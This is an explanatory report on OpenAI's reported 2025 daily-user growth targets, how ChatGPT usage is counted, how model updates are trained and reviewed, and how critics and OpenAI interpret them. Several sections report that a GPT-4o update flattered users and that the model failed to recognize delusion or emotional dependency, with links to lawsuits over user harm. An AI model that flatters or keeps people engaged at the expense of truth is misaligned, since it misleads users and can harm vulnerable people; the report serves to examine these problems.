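# OpenAI's reported daily-user targets in 2025 and their effect on ChatGPT's behavior

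## How ChatGPT's use is measured and its models are updated

ChatGPT is a chatbot from OpenAI, a San Francisco company that started in 2015 as a non-profit research group. OpenAI released it in late 2022 as a rough demonstration, and within three years about 800 million people were using it every week. It runs on a language model that OpenAI revises several times a year. A revision can change ChatGPT's tone as much as its abilities, so the same question may get a warmer or blunter answer than it did a month before.

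In November 2025, the New York Times reported that OpenAI closely tracked how many people returned to ChatGPT and aimed to have 5% more daily users by the end of the year (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*). The Wall Street Journal also reported late that year on the importance OpenAI gave to daily use. Critics think a growth target has shaped the chatbot's behavior. OpenAI replies that it is trying to make something useful, and that people returning is a sign of success. Much of the disagreement is about what usage figures count and where in a model's development they can influence it.

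### What the usage figures count

Daily active users (DAU) is the number of different people who use a product on a given day, so someone who opens ChatGPT forty times on a Tuesday counts once. Weekly active users (WAU) is the same count over a week. Retention is the share of users who come back after a set time, such as a day or a month. Time spent is how long people use the product, per visit or per person.

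The company counting users decides what qualifies as "use", and the threshold can be very low. OpenAI bought the analytics firm Statsig in 2025. Under the default setting described in Statsig's manual, *User Accounting Metrics (DAU/WAU/etc.)*, a person is active on any day the software logs an event for them. Clients can tighten this, for instance by counting only people who log in, or by excluding events such as the sending of a notification. In Meta's *Distribute and grow*, a guide for app developers, one second in the app is enough. Terms also vary, with Statsig using "retention" for new users and "stickiness" for the share of yesterday's users who are back today, while people ordinarily call both retention.

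Suppose that 100 people use a dictionary app for three minutes each every day, and another 100 use a chat app for two hours each every day. Both apps have 100 daily users, 100 weekly users and perfect day-to-day retention, but people spend forty times as long in the chat app. The chat app's owner could halve the length of every conversation without losing any daily users, as long as everybody still opened the app once a day. A company can therefore truthfully deny that it tries to increase time spent while still trying to increase its number of daily users.

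Daily and weekly counts also come apart. Over any week, the average number of daily users equals the number of weekly users multiplied by the average number of days on which each of them shows up, divided by seven:

average DAU = WAU × (average days active per user ÷ 7)

If the dictionary drew 700 people who each came on one day of the week, spread evenly, it would still have 100 daily users, but 700 weekly ones. A company can therefore raise daily users by 5% either by finding 5% more people or by getting its existing users to come 5% more often, say on 4.2 days a week instead of four. Either increase would count equally toward a target for daily users, though only the second is about habit.

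OpenAI usually publishes the number of weekly users. *208 posts tagged “chatgpt”*, a page on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog, quotes Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, who announced on 4 August 2025 that ChatGPT was about to reach 700 million weekly users, up from 500 million at the end of March. A year later OpenAI's products together had more than a billion, according to *OpenAI appoints Dali Rajic as Chief Revenue Officer* (Tarre, 2026). These figures indicate ChatGPT's reach, but they don't show how many days a week a typical person opens it.

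### How OpenAI came to track use

Turley joined OpenAI in the summer of 2022, after jobs at Dropbox and Instacart, to help it develop products that would earn money. He told the Times that in early 2023 OpenAI hired an audience measurement company to track, among other things, how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. "This was controversial at the time," Turley said. Until then OpenAI's researchers had judged their work by whether a demonstration impressed people. Turley recalled them asking why it would matter if anybody used the product, but the product team thought it did matter. By April 2025, Hill and Valentino-DeVries write, the rate at which people came back daily or weekly had become an important measure.

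The Times does not name the measurement company but reports that OpenAI has since bought it. The company may be Statsig. OpenAI's *Vijaye Raji to become CTO of Applications with acquisition of Statsig* (2025) describes Statsig as a platform for running experiments on products and says it had already played a central role in OpenAI's own work. The announcement does not mention the 2023 contract, so the match is a guess.

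In its August 2025 post *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*, OpenAI wrote that it pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, and that it does not measure success by time spent or clicks. OpenAI had therefore publicly drawn the distinction between the two invented apps above more than three months before the Times published its report.

Sam Altman is OpenAI's chief executive. Sarah Friar became its chief financial officer in June 2024 (OpenAI, 2024) and still held the post in August 2026, when she told staff that the company would go public in 2027 or sooner (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*). Fidji Simo was chief executive of Applications, the division that turns OpenAI's research into products, until she moved to a part-time advisory role in July 2026 because of illness (Stanciuc, 2026, *Fidji Simo steps down from OpenAI’s number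 two job*). Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, then took charge of the ChatGPT business (PYMNTS, 2026, *Greg Brockman Takes Over OpenAI Product Business After Fidji Simo’s Departure*).

### How OpenAI makes an update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025, is the fullest public description of how the company updates ChatGPT's models. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter or agree with people at the expense of truth or their interests. Days earlier, OpenAI had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users. GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model from May 2024 to August 2025, and in its first year OpenAI gave it five major updates that dealt mainly with personality and helpfulness.

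An update starts from a base model, which has already learned language and many facts from a huge body of text. The training that follows, called post-training, shapes the model's tone and conduct. OpenAI first trains the model on examples of ideal answers, some written by people and some by existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. A reward signal is a score for some quality of an answer. OpenAI's signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it fits the Model Spec (the company's published rules for how its models should behave), and whether users like it.

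These signals can conflict, so the model's behavior depends heavily on how much weight each one gets. For example, a user might ask about a poor business plan, and the model might produce a candid answer and a flattering one. The candid answer scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.4 for how much users like it, while the flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If accuracy carries 80% of the weight and liking 20%, the candid answer scores higher overall, 0.80 to 0.58. If the weights are 40% and 60%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.74 to 0.60. A change in weights can therefore favor flattery even if nobody intended it and the signals still measure the same things. OpenAI gives no formula, and a weighted sum is only the simplest way to combine scores, but the company does write that the choice of signals and their relative weighting shape the behavior that training produces.

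OpenAI tests many small changes to this recipe separately, then combines the promising ones in a single candidate model, which goes through several kinds of review.

Offline evaluations test a model on fixed sets of questions, without live users. They cover mathematics, coding, conversation and personality, and OpenAI uses the results to estimate how useful the model will be.

Safety evaluations can block a model's release. In May 2025, the evaluations that could do so mostly covered direct harm by a malicious user, such as someone looking for dangerous information. OpenAI also tested answers to high-stakes questions, such as those about suicide or health. It used its tests for deception and hallucination (inventing facts) more to track progress than to block releases. The most capable models also undergo tests for catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons, and red teaming,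 in which people inside and outside the company try to make the model misbehave.

Experienced staff also spend many hours talking to the candidate model to notice anything the metrics don't measure. OpenAI informally calls this a vibe check. The staff know the Model Spec well, but the company admits that their judgments are partly a matter of taste.

Finally, OpenAI runs a small A/B test, giving the candidate model to a small number of users and comparing them with users who stay on the existing one. It looks at how often people click thumbs up or thumbs down, which answer they prefer when they see two side by side, and what the post calls "usage patterns". Return visits are one such pattern, but they are hard to interpret because measures of them can change slowly. Someone who was active on all seven of the past seven days will score six or seven tomorrow whatever the model does. Statsig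 warns its clients that, for this reason, stickiness and similar rolling measures are prone to false alarms and missed effects in experiments.

People's reactions can affect a model at two points. During training, user signals such as thumbs up and down can become reward signals and change what the model learns. In OpenAI's account, usage patterns appear only later, in the A/B test, where they help the company choose between models it has already trained. A model can come to please people too much through the reward signals even if nobody looks at daily user numbers. The same can happen without any change to training if the company habitually picks the candidate that people return to most.

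After all this, people decide whether to release the update. OpenAI describes no rule for making that decision from the results, and in April 2025 it had to weigh good test scores against some testers' unease. In the same post, it promised to treat problems with personality, hallucination or deception as grounds to block a release, even if the only evidence was a tester's impression and the A/B test looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy and, in some cases, a trial phase with volunteers.

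A team called Model Behavior did the vibe check of April 2025. It was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, which it had changed over the years from cautious and robotic to warmer and more friendly. According to the Times, the team gave its opinion after the A/B test; OpenAI's list of reviews doesn't specify the order. The team had roughly 14 researchers. TechBriefly's *OpenAI merges Model Behavior team into Post Training* (2025) reports that an August 2025 memo moved it into the larger Post Training team, and that its founding leader, Joanne Jang, left to start a new project inside the company. The work continued under a similar name. OpenAI's job advertisement *Research Engineer / Research Scientist* describes a Personality & Model Behavior team that is particularly interested in models that feel tailored to each user.

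### Main events

Two of the events below are internal alerts. OpenAI grades urgent work by color, from yellow through orange to red, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI’s Sam Altman issues ‘code red’ to bolster ChatGPT’s quality*. In a code red, the company tells employees to drop lower-priority tasks and concentrate on a single goal. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025) that the company had declared several before the one reported in December 2025.

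- **Late March 2025:** OpenAI releases an update to GPT-4o that staff call GG.
- **25 April 2025:** OpenAI completes the release of the next update, HH, and users soon complain of flattery.
- **28 April 2025:** OpenAI begins to withdraw HH and goes back to GG.
- **2 May 2025:** OpenAI publishes its account of how it trains and reviews updates.
- **4 August 2025:** OpenAI writes that it watches return visits, and introduces reminders to take a break during long sessions.
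- **7 August 2025:** GPT-5 replaces GPT-4o as the default model, and many users find it colder.
- **8 August 2025:** Altman announces that subscribers to the paid Plus plan may keep using GPT-4o.
- **August 2025:** The parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in April after discussing it with ChatGPT, sue OpenAI for wrongful death.
- **2 September 2025:** OpenAI announces that it is buying Statsig.
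- **October 2025:** Turley declares a code orange and links to a memo that contains the goal for daily users.
- **Mid-October 2025:** Altman writes that OpenAI has been able to mitigate the serious mental health problems, and signals a return to a friendlier ChatGPT.
- **November 2025:** The New York Times publishes its investigation.
- **1 December 2025:** Altman declares a code red to improve ChatGPT, in a memo that the Wall Street Journal obtained and the Associated Press (2025) summarized.
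- **27 April 2026:** The Journal reports that ChatGPT missed a target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026).
- **July 2026:** Simo steps down, and Brockman takes over the ChatGPT business.
- **28 July 2026:** The Information reports that ChatGPT is close to one billion weekly users, seven months after the target date.
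- **Mid-August 2026:** OpenAI's products together pass one billion weekly users.

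## The reported targets and the sources behind them

The goal of 5% more daily users appears in the closing lines of a long article. Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the article, including executives, safety engineers and researchers. Some spoke with the company's approval, and others asked for anonymity because they feared losing their jobs. Most of the article is about people who came to harm while using ChatGPT and how OpenAI responded.

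### The October code orange and the 5% goal

In October 2025, Turley declared a "Code Orange" in an urgent announcement to all employees, according to the Times. Turley wrote that OpenAI was facing "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. The announcement linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. Four employees with access to OpenAI's Slack described the announcement.

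The Times quotes one phrase of the announcement but paraphrases the remark about the safer model and everything it reports from the memo. Without the exact wording, it is unclear whether the 5% increase was a firm commitment or a stretch goal, and whether "daily users" meant the count on 31 December or an average over the month. The reporters attribute the announcement to the four employees but give no separate source for the memo, although anyone who could read the announcement could presumably open the link.

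Still, four people is good support for an account of a company-wide message, and OpenAI could easily have denied a false one. The Times article includes no denial or other comment from OpenAI on the memo. Hannah Wong, OpenAI's spokesperson, told the Times that the company aims for "healthy engagement" and treats return visits as a sign that people find ChatGPT useful, but she was defending the practice of tracking those visits.

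The Wall Street Journal confirmed part of the story in December 2025. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) mentions internal dashboards that track daily active users. Jonathan Low's blog carries a longer text of the article, titled *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025). There, the Journal reports that OpenAI executives declared a code orange in October and pushed staff to speed up ChatGPT's growth. It also reports that OpenAI tracked how much GPT-4o contributed to daily user counts and touted those counts to employees at town-hall meetings and in Slack. The Journal cites "people familiar with the matter" and people who worked on the model, but doesn't say how many. It doesn't mention the 5%, so the Times is the only source for that number, though both newspapers reported the code orange.

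A spokeswoman told the Journal that winning users did not conflict with doing advanced research. OpenAI plans to spread the benefits of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can outthink people at almost any task, by getting many people to use its tools.

The Journal describes two code oranges at OpenAI in 2025. OpenAI declared one in the spring over sycophancy and put more resources into understanding and fixing it, while the one in October was about growth. OpenAI used the same alert level for a safety problem and a commercial one, so a mention of "the code orange" without a date could refer to either.

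Reporting from before the Times article also suggests that OpenAI wanted people to come back every day. The Information, a technology news site, published *OpenAI Readies Itself for Its Facebook Era* in October 2025. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's memory could turn personal details into ads* summarizes that report and describes the goal as getting people to log in daily rather than just weekly or monthly. The summary gives no percentage or deadline. Some of the same employees may have spoken to both The Information and the Times, which would make the two reports less independent than they look.

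### The goal of one billion weekly users

OpenAI's goal of one billion users had been public for almost a year by then. The Financial Times reported it around the start of December 2024, in an article reproduced in Today in the Markets' *OpenAI targets 1bn users in next phase of growth*. ChatGPT had 250 million weekly users, and OpenAI wanted to reach a billion "over the coming year". Friar and two other executives spoke on the record, but the newspaper stated the goal in its own words and did not say whether it meant weekly or monthly users. An investor in OpenAI thought the goal was realistic because Apple was building ChatGPT into its devices. On that view, most of the growth would come from new users.

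The Journal reported on 27 April 2026, citing unidentified people familiar with the matter, that ChatGPT had missed a target of reaching one billion weekly users by the end of 2025. Business Standard's *OpenAI missed sales, user targets, fueling spending concerns* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's summary, adds that OpenAI had also missed several monthly sales targets in 2026 and was struggling with subscriber cancellations. ChatGPT's growth had slowed toward the end of 2025, according to the Reuters summary in Tuoi Tre News' *OpenAI falls short of revenue and user targets* (2026).

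OpenAI attacked the report without disputing the missed user target. In response to the Journal's claim that Friar had worried about paying for computing power, she and Altman told Reuters, "This is ridiculous," and said they were "totally aligned" on buying as much of it as they could. Steve Sharpe, a spokesperson, called the report "clickbait," according to The Next Web's *OpenAI called the growth report clickbait*. Friar was more careful in an interview a few days later. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI CFO Sees 'Vertical Wall of Demand' for Products* (2026) quotes her as saying that OpenAI was "beating our plan at the highest level," but that she didn't want to claim that "we hit on absolutely everything."

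OpenAI's own figures also suggest that ChatGPT missed the target. In February 2026 the company announced that ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, according to 9to5Mac's *ChatGPT user base surges 350% in 18 months*. If ChatGPT had reached a billion by December, it would have had to lose many users within two months, and nobody has suggested that it did. In late July, The Information reported, based on figures OpenAI had shared internally, that ChatGPT was about to reach a billion, seven months late. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap*, published in September 2026, gives 1.2 billion weekly users "in all", which may include people who use only OpenAI's other products.

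### The goal for ChatGPT Agent

According to The Information, OpenAI also wanted 10% of ChatGPT's weekly users to use ChatGPT Agent, but missed that goal. The feature, which OpenAI launched in July 2025, carries out tasks on a computer, such as building a financial model or buying ingredients for a dinner party.

A person with knowledge of the project told The Information that the feature peaked at four million paying weekly users, around the time of its launch. That was about 11% of the 35 million people who then paid for ChatGPT and used it weekly, but 0.6% of all 680 million weekly users. A few months later, the feature had fewer than one million paying weekly users. The source said this was because people didn't quite know what to do with such an agent.

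It is unclear whether the 10% goal referred to all weekly users or only paying users. If it meant all weekly users, OpenAI needed 68 million people to use a feature it had built for subscribers, and it had only about half that many subscribers. The company would have had to open the feature to free users or gain subscribers very quickly. If it meant paying users, ChatGPT Agent met the goal at launch and then lost most of its audience. The Information described the goal as missed, which fits the first reading better, or the second if use had to last.

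The episode is a useful comparison for the daily-user goal. OpenAI also wanted people to use ChatGPT for particular kinds of work, and missing a goal there had no obvious connection to the chatbot's warmth. The company halved its forecast for 2025 revenue from agents, to $1.4 billion.

### What the goals demanded

A 5% increase was a modest goal by ChatGPT's standards. If Turley sent the announcement about ten weeks before the end of the year, daily users had to grow by roughly 2% a month to reach it. The exact date is not public, but the required growth would be about 1.6% a month starting from October 1 and 2.5% starting from October 31.

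The Times mentions "hundreds of millions of users a day" in the spring of 2025, which implies at least 200 million. Daily users can't outnumber weekly users, and ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in October. If daily use had not fallen since the spring, a 5% rise meant between 10 million and 40 million more people on an average day.

Reaching one billion weekly users was much harder. ChatGPT had 800 million in early October, so it had to grow by a quarter in less than three months, or about 8% a month. The table compares that rate with the growth implied by the published figures. The rates are approximate because the published figures are rounded.

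| Period | Weekly users | Growth per month |
|---|---|---|
| End of March to early August 2025 | 500 million to 700 million | 8–9% |
| Early August to early October 2025 | 700 million to 800 million | 7% |
| **Needed from early October to the end of 2025** | **800 million to 1 billion** | **8%** |
| Early October 2025 to February 2026 | 800 million to 900 million | 2.5% |
| February to late July 2026 | 900 million to almost 1 billion | 2% |

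ChatGPT had grown that fast in the spring and summer, but its growth was slowing by October and then slowed much more. The slowdown was probably uneven. The Information reported in December 2025 that ChatGPT was near 900 million weekly users, so most of the growth between October and February may have come in the first two months.

Daily and weekly users can grow at different rates, so the weekly figures can't show whether ChatGPT met its daily goal. Suppose that in October the 800 million weekly users opened ChatGPT on an average of four days a week. That would make about 457 million daily users. If OpenAI had then met both goals exactly, it would have had one billion weekly users and 480 million daily users, and the average weekly user would have opened ChatGPT on only 3.4 days a week. Whatever the starting average, meeting both goals exactly would have reduced it by 16%.

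More likely, OpenAI set the two goals at different times, since it would be odd to plan for that drop. The company was already aiming for a billion in 2024, when it hoped to quadruple its audience in a year. The 5% goal may have been what Turley considered achievable after growth had slowed.

The comparison also matters for the claim that the daily goal pushed OpenAI to make ChatGPT habit-forming. If weekly users rose by about 10% between October and December, as the rounded figures suggest, and people came as often as before, daily users would also have risen by about 10%. OpenAI could then have met its goal twice over without making anyone more attached to ChatGPT. However, new users may come less often than established ones, and existing users may have been gradually leaving. In either case, the company would also have needed to work on getting people to return.

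According to an account that Willison quotes, the image generator OpenAI added to ChatGPT in March 2025 drew 100 million new users in its first week, more than the 5% goal required. Many of them may not have come back regularly, but the example shows that OpenAI could raise its user numbers without changing the chatbot's personality.

### Competition from Google

Turley blamed competition in his announcement, and Google was the main threat to ChatGPT among ordinary users. Google's image generator, Nano Banana, became very popular in August 2025, and its Gemini app briefly replaced ChatGPT at the top of the app store, according to the Journal text on Low's blog. Gemini had 650 million monthly users in October, according to Fortune (2025).

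Estimates from the research firm Sensor Tower, which The Information published that December, show the same trend. Between August and November, Gemini's monthly users rose by about 30%, to 346 million, while ChatGPT's rose by about 5%, to 810 million. Visits to Gemini's website doubled, and visits to ChatGPT's rose by about 1%.

These estimates are more useful for showing the direction of change than the size of either audience. Sensor Tower credited Gemini with about half as many monthly users as Google did. Its monthly figure for ChatGPT was close to OpenAI's weekly figure, but the monthly count should be clearly higher because many people use a chatbot in some weeks and not in others. Comparing a company's own count with an outside estimate can make the race look closer than it was. In February 2026, Fortune (2026) compared Google's count of 750 million monthly Gemini users with an estimate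 of 810 million for ChatGPT, the same number Sensor Tower had published, and concluded that the gap was closing rapidly. A few months earlier, Sensor Tower's own estimates had put ChatGPT at more than twice Gemini's size.

The pressure on OpenAI in October came from Gemini's growth up to that point and from ChatGPT's own slowdown. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone*, summarizing The Information's report of July 2026, attributes that slowdown partly to competition and partly to the backlash against GPT-5. Many accounts of OpenAI's troubles that autumn emphasize Gemini 3, which outscored OpenAI's best model on several tests. Google released it in November, after Turley's announcement, so it helps explain Altman's warning to staff of "rough vibes" and "temporary economic headwinds", which Fortune reported, and the code red of 1 December, but not the October memo.

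### Computing costs and revenue

OpenAI also needed growth to pay its bills. During the summer and fall of 2025, Altman signed deals for up to $1.4 trillion of data centers, chips and other infrastructure, according to the Journal. Muppidi's *OpenAI Hits $12 Billion in Annualized Revenue* reported that summer that OpenAI was taking in about $12 billion a year. By the end of the year, the rate was above $20 billion, Friar wrote in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (January 2026). The commitments, which covered many years, came to about 70 times annual revenue at the later rate. By spring 2026, OpenAI was planning to spend about $600 billion by 2030, which The Next Web describes as a reduction from the $1.4 trillion.

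OpenAI faced a risk because it had to arrange computing power long before it knew how many customers it would have. Friar acknowledged that such commitments are made years in advance and that growth is uneven, but wrote that contracts were flexible and that OpenAI committed money in stages as demand appeared. The Next Web takes a harsher view, that OpenAI is bound by contract to spend against revenue it only hopes to earn. The details of the contracts would show which account is more accurate, but slower growth was bad for OpenAI under either one.

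Most ChatGPT users pay nothing, so OpenAI has to find ways to make money from a large audience. In July 2025, about 35 million people, or 5% of weekly users, were paying $20 or $200 a month. Reuters, summarizing a report by The Information, wrote that OpenAI expected 2.6 billion weekly users by 2030, with 8.5% of them paying (*OpenAI projects 220 million paying ChatGPT users by 2030*, LexisNexis). At $20 a month, those 220 million subscribers would bring in about $53 billion a year. The Next Web puts OpenAI's 2030 revenue target at $280 billion, more than five times as much, so most of the money would have to come from higher prices, businesses, advertising and other sources.

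Advertising gives OpenAI a direct reason to care about daily use, since a free user who opens ChatGPT every day sees more advertisements than one who opens it once a week. OpenAI's advertising business launched in February 2026 and within six weeks was earning at a rate of $100 million a year. Friar wrote in her article that as AI moves "from novelty to habit," use becomes "deeper and more persistent," and that this predictability strengthens the platform's economics. This is stronger evidence of the company's thinking than an anonymous account, because the chief financial officer published it under her own name. It shows why OpenAI would want people to come back, but not that anyone changed the model's behavior to achieve that.

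### Staff from Meta

Some employees worried that OpenAI was coming to resemble Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. The Information found about 630 people on LinkedIn who listed OpenAI as their current employer and had previously worked at Meta, roughly 20% of OpenAI's 3,000 staff. The former Meta employees had their own Slack channel. Simo, who had risen to run Facebook during a decade at Meta, raised the subject at her first all-hands meeting in the summer of 2025. She told employees she wanted to do things differently at OpenAI, according to two people who worked there, but she didn't reassure everyone.

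According to The Decoder's summary of another outlet's report, an internal task force later asked staff whether OpenAI was becoming "too much like Meta". Some employees also objected to what they saw as attempts to farm engagement, such as ending an answer with several suggestions for what to ask next. The summary also describes signs that growth targets had begun to influence post-training, where engagement measures were reportedly taking precedence. This is the most serious complaint because it concerns the model's own behavior, but the summary doesn't identify which measures were involved or how anyone used them.

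The number of former Meta employees is weak evidence about how OpenAI makes decisions. Meta employs researchers, recruiters and security engineers as well as people who work on user growth, and The Information's headcount doesn't separate them. LinkedIn profiles may also be out of date. The seniority of some of the former Meta employees is stronger evidence. Besides Simo, they included Vijaye Raji, the chief technology officer of Applications, and the heads of marketing and recruiting.

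However, OpenAI was interested in usage figures before most of this hiring, so the newcomers may have strengthened its interest in growth but can't have started it. Turley had begun tracking return visits in early 2023. The Decoder also reports that Mira Murati, a former chief technology officer, opposed the intense focus on user growth, and that the change in culture contributed to her departure. Murati left in 2024, the year before Simo took charge of Applications.

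### What is still unknown

Neither the Times nor the Journal gives the daily user count from which OpenAI measured the 5%. The Times doesn't describe the memo's other goals, which could change its meaning considerably. A list that also included faster answers and fewer harmful ones would suggest a general plan to improve the product, while a list made up entirely of growth figures would support the critics. The memo is from October, so it can't have influenced the April update that made ChatGPT flatter users. If OpenAI had a numerical target for daily users that spring, it has not become public.

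It is also unclear whether ChatGPT met the goal. Friar wrote on 18 January 2026 that both weekly and daily users "continue to produce all-time highs." A 5% rise would fit that statement, but so would a 1% rise or a record set after the end of the year. In early December 2025, Gizmodo cited reports that ChatGPT's daily use had fallen while Gemini's was climbing. Both accounts could be true if ChatGPT's use dipped in the autumn and recovered over the following weeks. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing its average number of daily users for October and December.

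None of these reports shows whether anyone's pay or promotion depended on meeting the 5% target. A manager who would lose a bonus over a missed target has a personal reason to choose the version of ChatGPT that brings the most people back. If the memo only told teams what to work on, they could miss the target with few personal consequences, and would have found it easier to turn down a version that was popular but flattering.

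## How critics, OpenAI and users interpret the reports

OpenAI has written that it counts how many people come back to ChatGPT, but critics, the company and users disagree about what a return means. Critics think it can be a symptom of dependence, while OpenAI regards it as a sign that the product works. The users who campaigned to keep GPT-4o also treat their loyalty as proof of the model's worth, but many are furious with OpenAI for withdrawing it.

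### The critics' view

Critics argue that daily-user targets can make ChatGPT more flattering even if nobody at OpenAI wants that. Some people come back because the last answer was correct, and others because ChatGPT praised them or kept them company, but both groups count equally as daily users. If the company keeps the most popular version at every update, the model becomes steadily more pleasing, without anyone having to check whether it has also become more useful.

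Critics point to the precedent of social media, where companies ranked posts by what brought people back and kept them scrolling. Jim Steyer, founder and chief executive of the child-advocacy group Common Sense Media, told the Wall Street Journal that years of putting engagement first had led to "a full-blown mental health crisis." In the copy of the article that Low reposted, Steyer then asks whether AI companies will learn from those mistakes, which leaves open whether OpenAI has already repeated them.

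Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, thinks the company had a warning years ago. In 2020, before ChatGPT existed, outside developers could already build products on OpenAI's language model. One such product was Replika, an app for creating AI friends. Many of its users fell in love with their companions, and when Replika began to charge for erotic messages, distraught users wrote online that they needed the companions to cope with depression and suicidal thoughts. Krueger tested OpenAI's technology with questions about suicide and eating disorders and sometimes got disturbing, detailed guidance. She thought letting Replika use the model was risky, but other employees argued that adults should be free to do what they wanted. OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together.

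Krueger told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that training chatbots to engage people and "keep them coming back" carried risks, and that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen." Unlike Replika, ChatGPT was not sold as a companion, but the risk Krueger describes comes from training a chatbot to bring people back, which a company can also do with a general assistant.

Lawyers for people suing OpenAI allege that engagement and long conversations took priority over safety in GPT-4o, and they compare the model to social-media sites accused of pushing users into echo chambers. A February 2026 Wall Street Journal article, republished by the Greek newspaper To Vima, quotes Jay Edelson, who represents some of the plaintiffs, as saying that OpenAI should have acted sooner: "They had knowledge that their chatbot was killing people." Munmun De Choudhury, a Georgia Institute of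 Technology professor who sits on the well-being council that OpenAI set up after reports of users' delusions, describes GPT-4o in similar terms. She called the model very sycophantic and said it "kept a lot of people glued to it," which could be harmful.

Zoë Hitzig, who spent two years as a researcher at OpenAI helping to shape how it built and priced its models, connected the reports about daily users with advertising. She resigned on 9 February 2026, the day OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT, and explained why in a New York Times essay titled "OpenAI Is Making the Mistakes Facebook Made. I Quit," according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026).

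Hitzig does not object to advertising itself, because AI is expensive and somebody has to pay for it. She worries that advertising based on what people have told ChatGPT could manipulate them in ways that nobody yet knows how to detect or prevent. Users have confided medical fears, relationship problems and religious beliefs, partly because they thought they were talking to something with no ulterior agenda. She expects OpenAI's first advertisements to follow its published rules, but she thinks later ones may not, because the company is building a business that gives it strong reasons to override those rules.

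She cites Facebook as an example of how such rules weaken. In its early years, Facebook promised users control over their data and a vote on policy changes. It later abolished the votes, and the Federal Trade Commission found that privacy changes Facebook had advertised as giving users more control gave them less. The promises eroded gradually under an advertising model that rewarded engagement.

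Hitzig thinks the same erosion may have begun at OpenAI. In the full text of her essay, which the Indian newspaper DT Next published as *OpenAI is making the mistakes Facebook made*, she cites reports that the company already optimizes for daily active users, "likely by encouraging the model to be more flattering and sycophantic." Although Hitzig is a former OpenAI researcher, she credits the claim about daily users to press reports, and the word "likely" marks the claim about flattery as an inference. She gives no new evidence that OpenAI tuned the model to raise daily use, but she adds an argument about where such a practice would lead once each visit also earned advertising money.

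She proposes three ways to change the incentive. Businesses that use AI to replace expensive labor could pay a surcharge to fund free access for everyone else, much as American telecom carriers pay into a fund for rural service. An independent board that includes user representatives could have binding authority over the use of conversations for advertising. Or users could put their data in a cooperative with a legal duty to act in their interests, as members of the Swiss health-data cooperative MIDATA do.

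Steven Adler, who once led product safety at OpenAI, also distrusts the company, but he doesn't argue from usage figures. His New York Times essay appeared in October 2025, before the newspaper reported the goal for daily users. In the version published as DT Next's *Moral hazard*, Adler writes that OpenAI wants its products to be safe but has a record of ignoring well-known risks. His main example is the April 2025 update. OpenAI had not tested it for sycophancy, though researchers had known of the problem for years and a test would have used less than $10 of computing power. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now*, Adler also asks what such tests would have shown, and whether preventing bad behavior is simply harder than companies can manage today.

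Adler blames competition. When he interviewed at OpenAI in 2020, its charter warned against a race that left no time for adequate safety precautions. In early 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek drew worldwide attention, Altman called it "invigorating to have a new competitor" and promised to bring some releases forward. If Adler is right, the daily-user target results from the race more than it causes the harm, and dropping it would not make OpenAI more careful.

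Adler wants proof that things have improved. OpenAI had just published figures on how many users showed signs of psychosis or suicidal thinking, but it gave no earlier figures for comparison. He proposes regular public reports, perhaps every quarter, like those that YouTube, Meta and Reddit already publish on other safety matters. The Center for Humane Technology, an American group that campaigns against harmful technology design, took his essay as a case for legislation. The group's *OpenAI’s plans for “erotica” proves why trust isn’t enough* attributes AI's biggest problem to the structure of the industry rather than to the technology.

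### OpenAI's view

OpenAI's fullest answer is a post it published on 4 August 2025, before either newspaper's report. It wrote that it wants people to solve a problem or learn something "and then get back to your life," and that its goal "isn't to hold your attention, but to help you use it well." It said it cares more about whether people leave having done what they came for than about time spent or clicks. In one of its examples, ChatGPT explains lab results that a person doesn't understand and suggests questions for the doctor, and the doctor and patient then decide what to do next. OpenAI also wrote that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked, and that ChatGPT Agent can book an appointment or summarize an inbox while the user does something else.

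In OpenAI's account, return visits are evidence that ChatGPT is useful. Someone who gets a good explanation of their lab results has a reason to bring the next set, but may go elsewhere after a bad one. OpenAI also argues that its commercial interests match those of its users, because people whom ChatGPT really helps will eventually subscribe and stay subscribed.

In the post, OpenAI acknowledged that after the April update ChatGPT had told people what sounded nice instead of what would help, and that GPT-4o had in rare cases failed to recognize signs of delusion or emotional dependency. It promised to measure usefulness over the long term, "not just whether you liked the answer in the moment." It also announced a change in how ChatGPT would handle personal dilemmas, so that a user who asks whether to leave a boyfriend should get help weighing the decision rather than a verdict. OpenAI's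 test for all of this is whether its staff would feel reassured if someone they loved turned to ChatGPT for support.

Turley defended the same position in interviews that month. He and Rachitsky spoke the day before GPT-5's launch, two days after the post, according to *Inside ChatGPT*. Rachitsky had heard that about 90% of new users were still using ChatGPT after one month and 80% after six. Turley would not confirm the figures, but told Lenny's Podcast that retention "is actually the thing we look at" and that the company didn't care at all how much time people spent. He said he had worried in ChatGPT's early days that it was a cool product nobody would need twice, but stopped worrying when people were still using it three months later.

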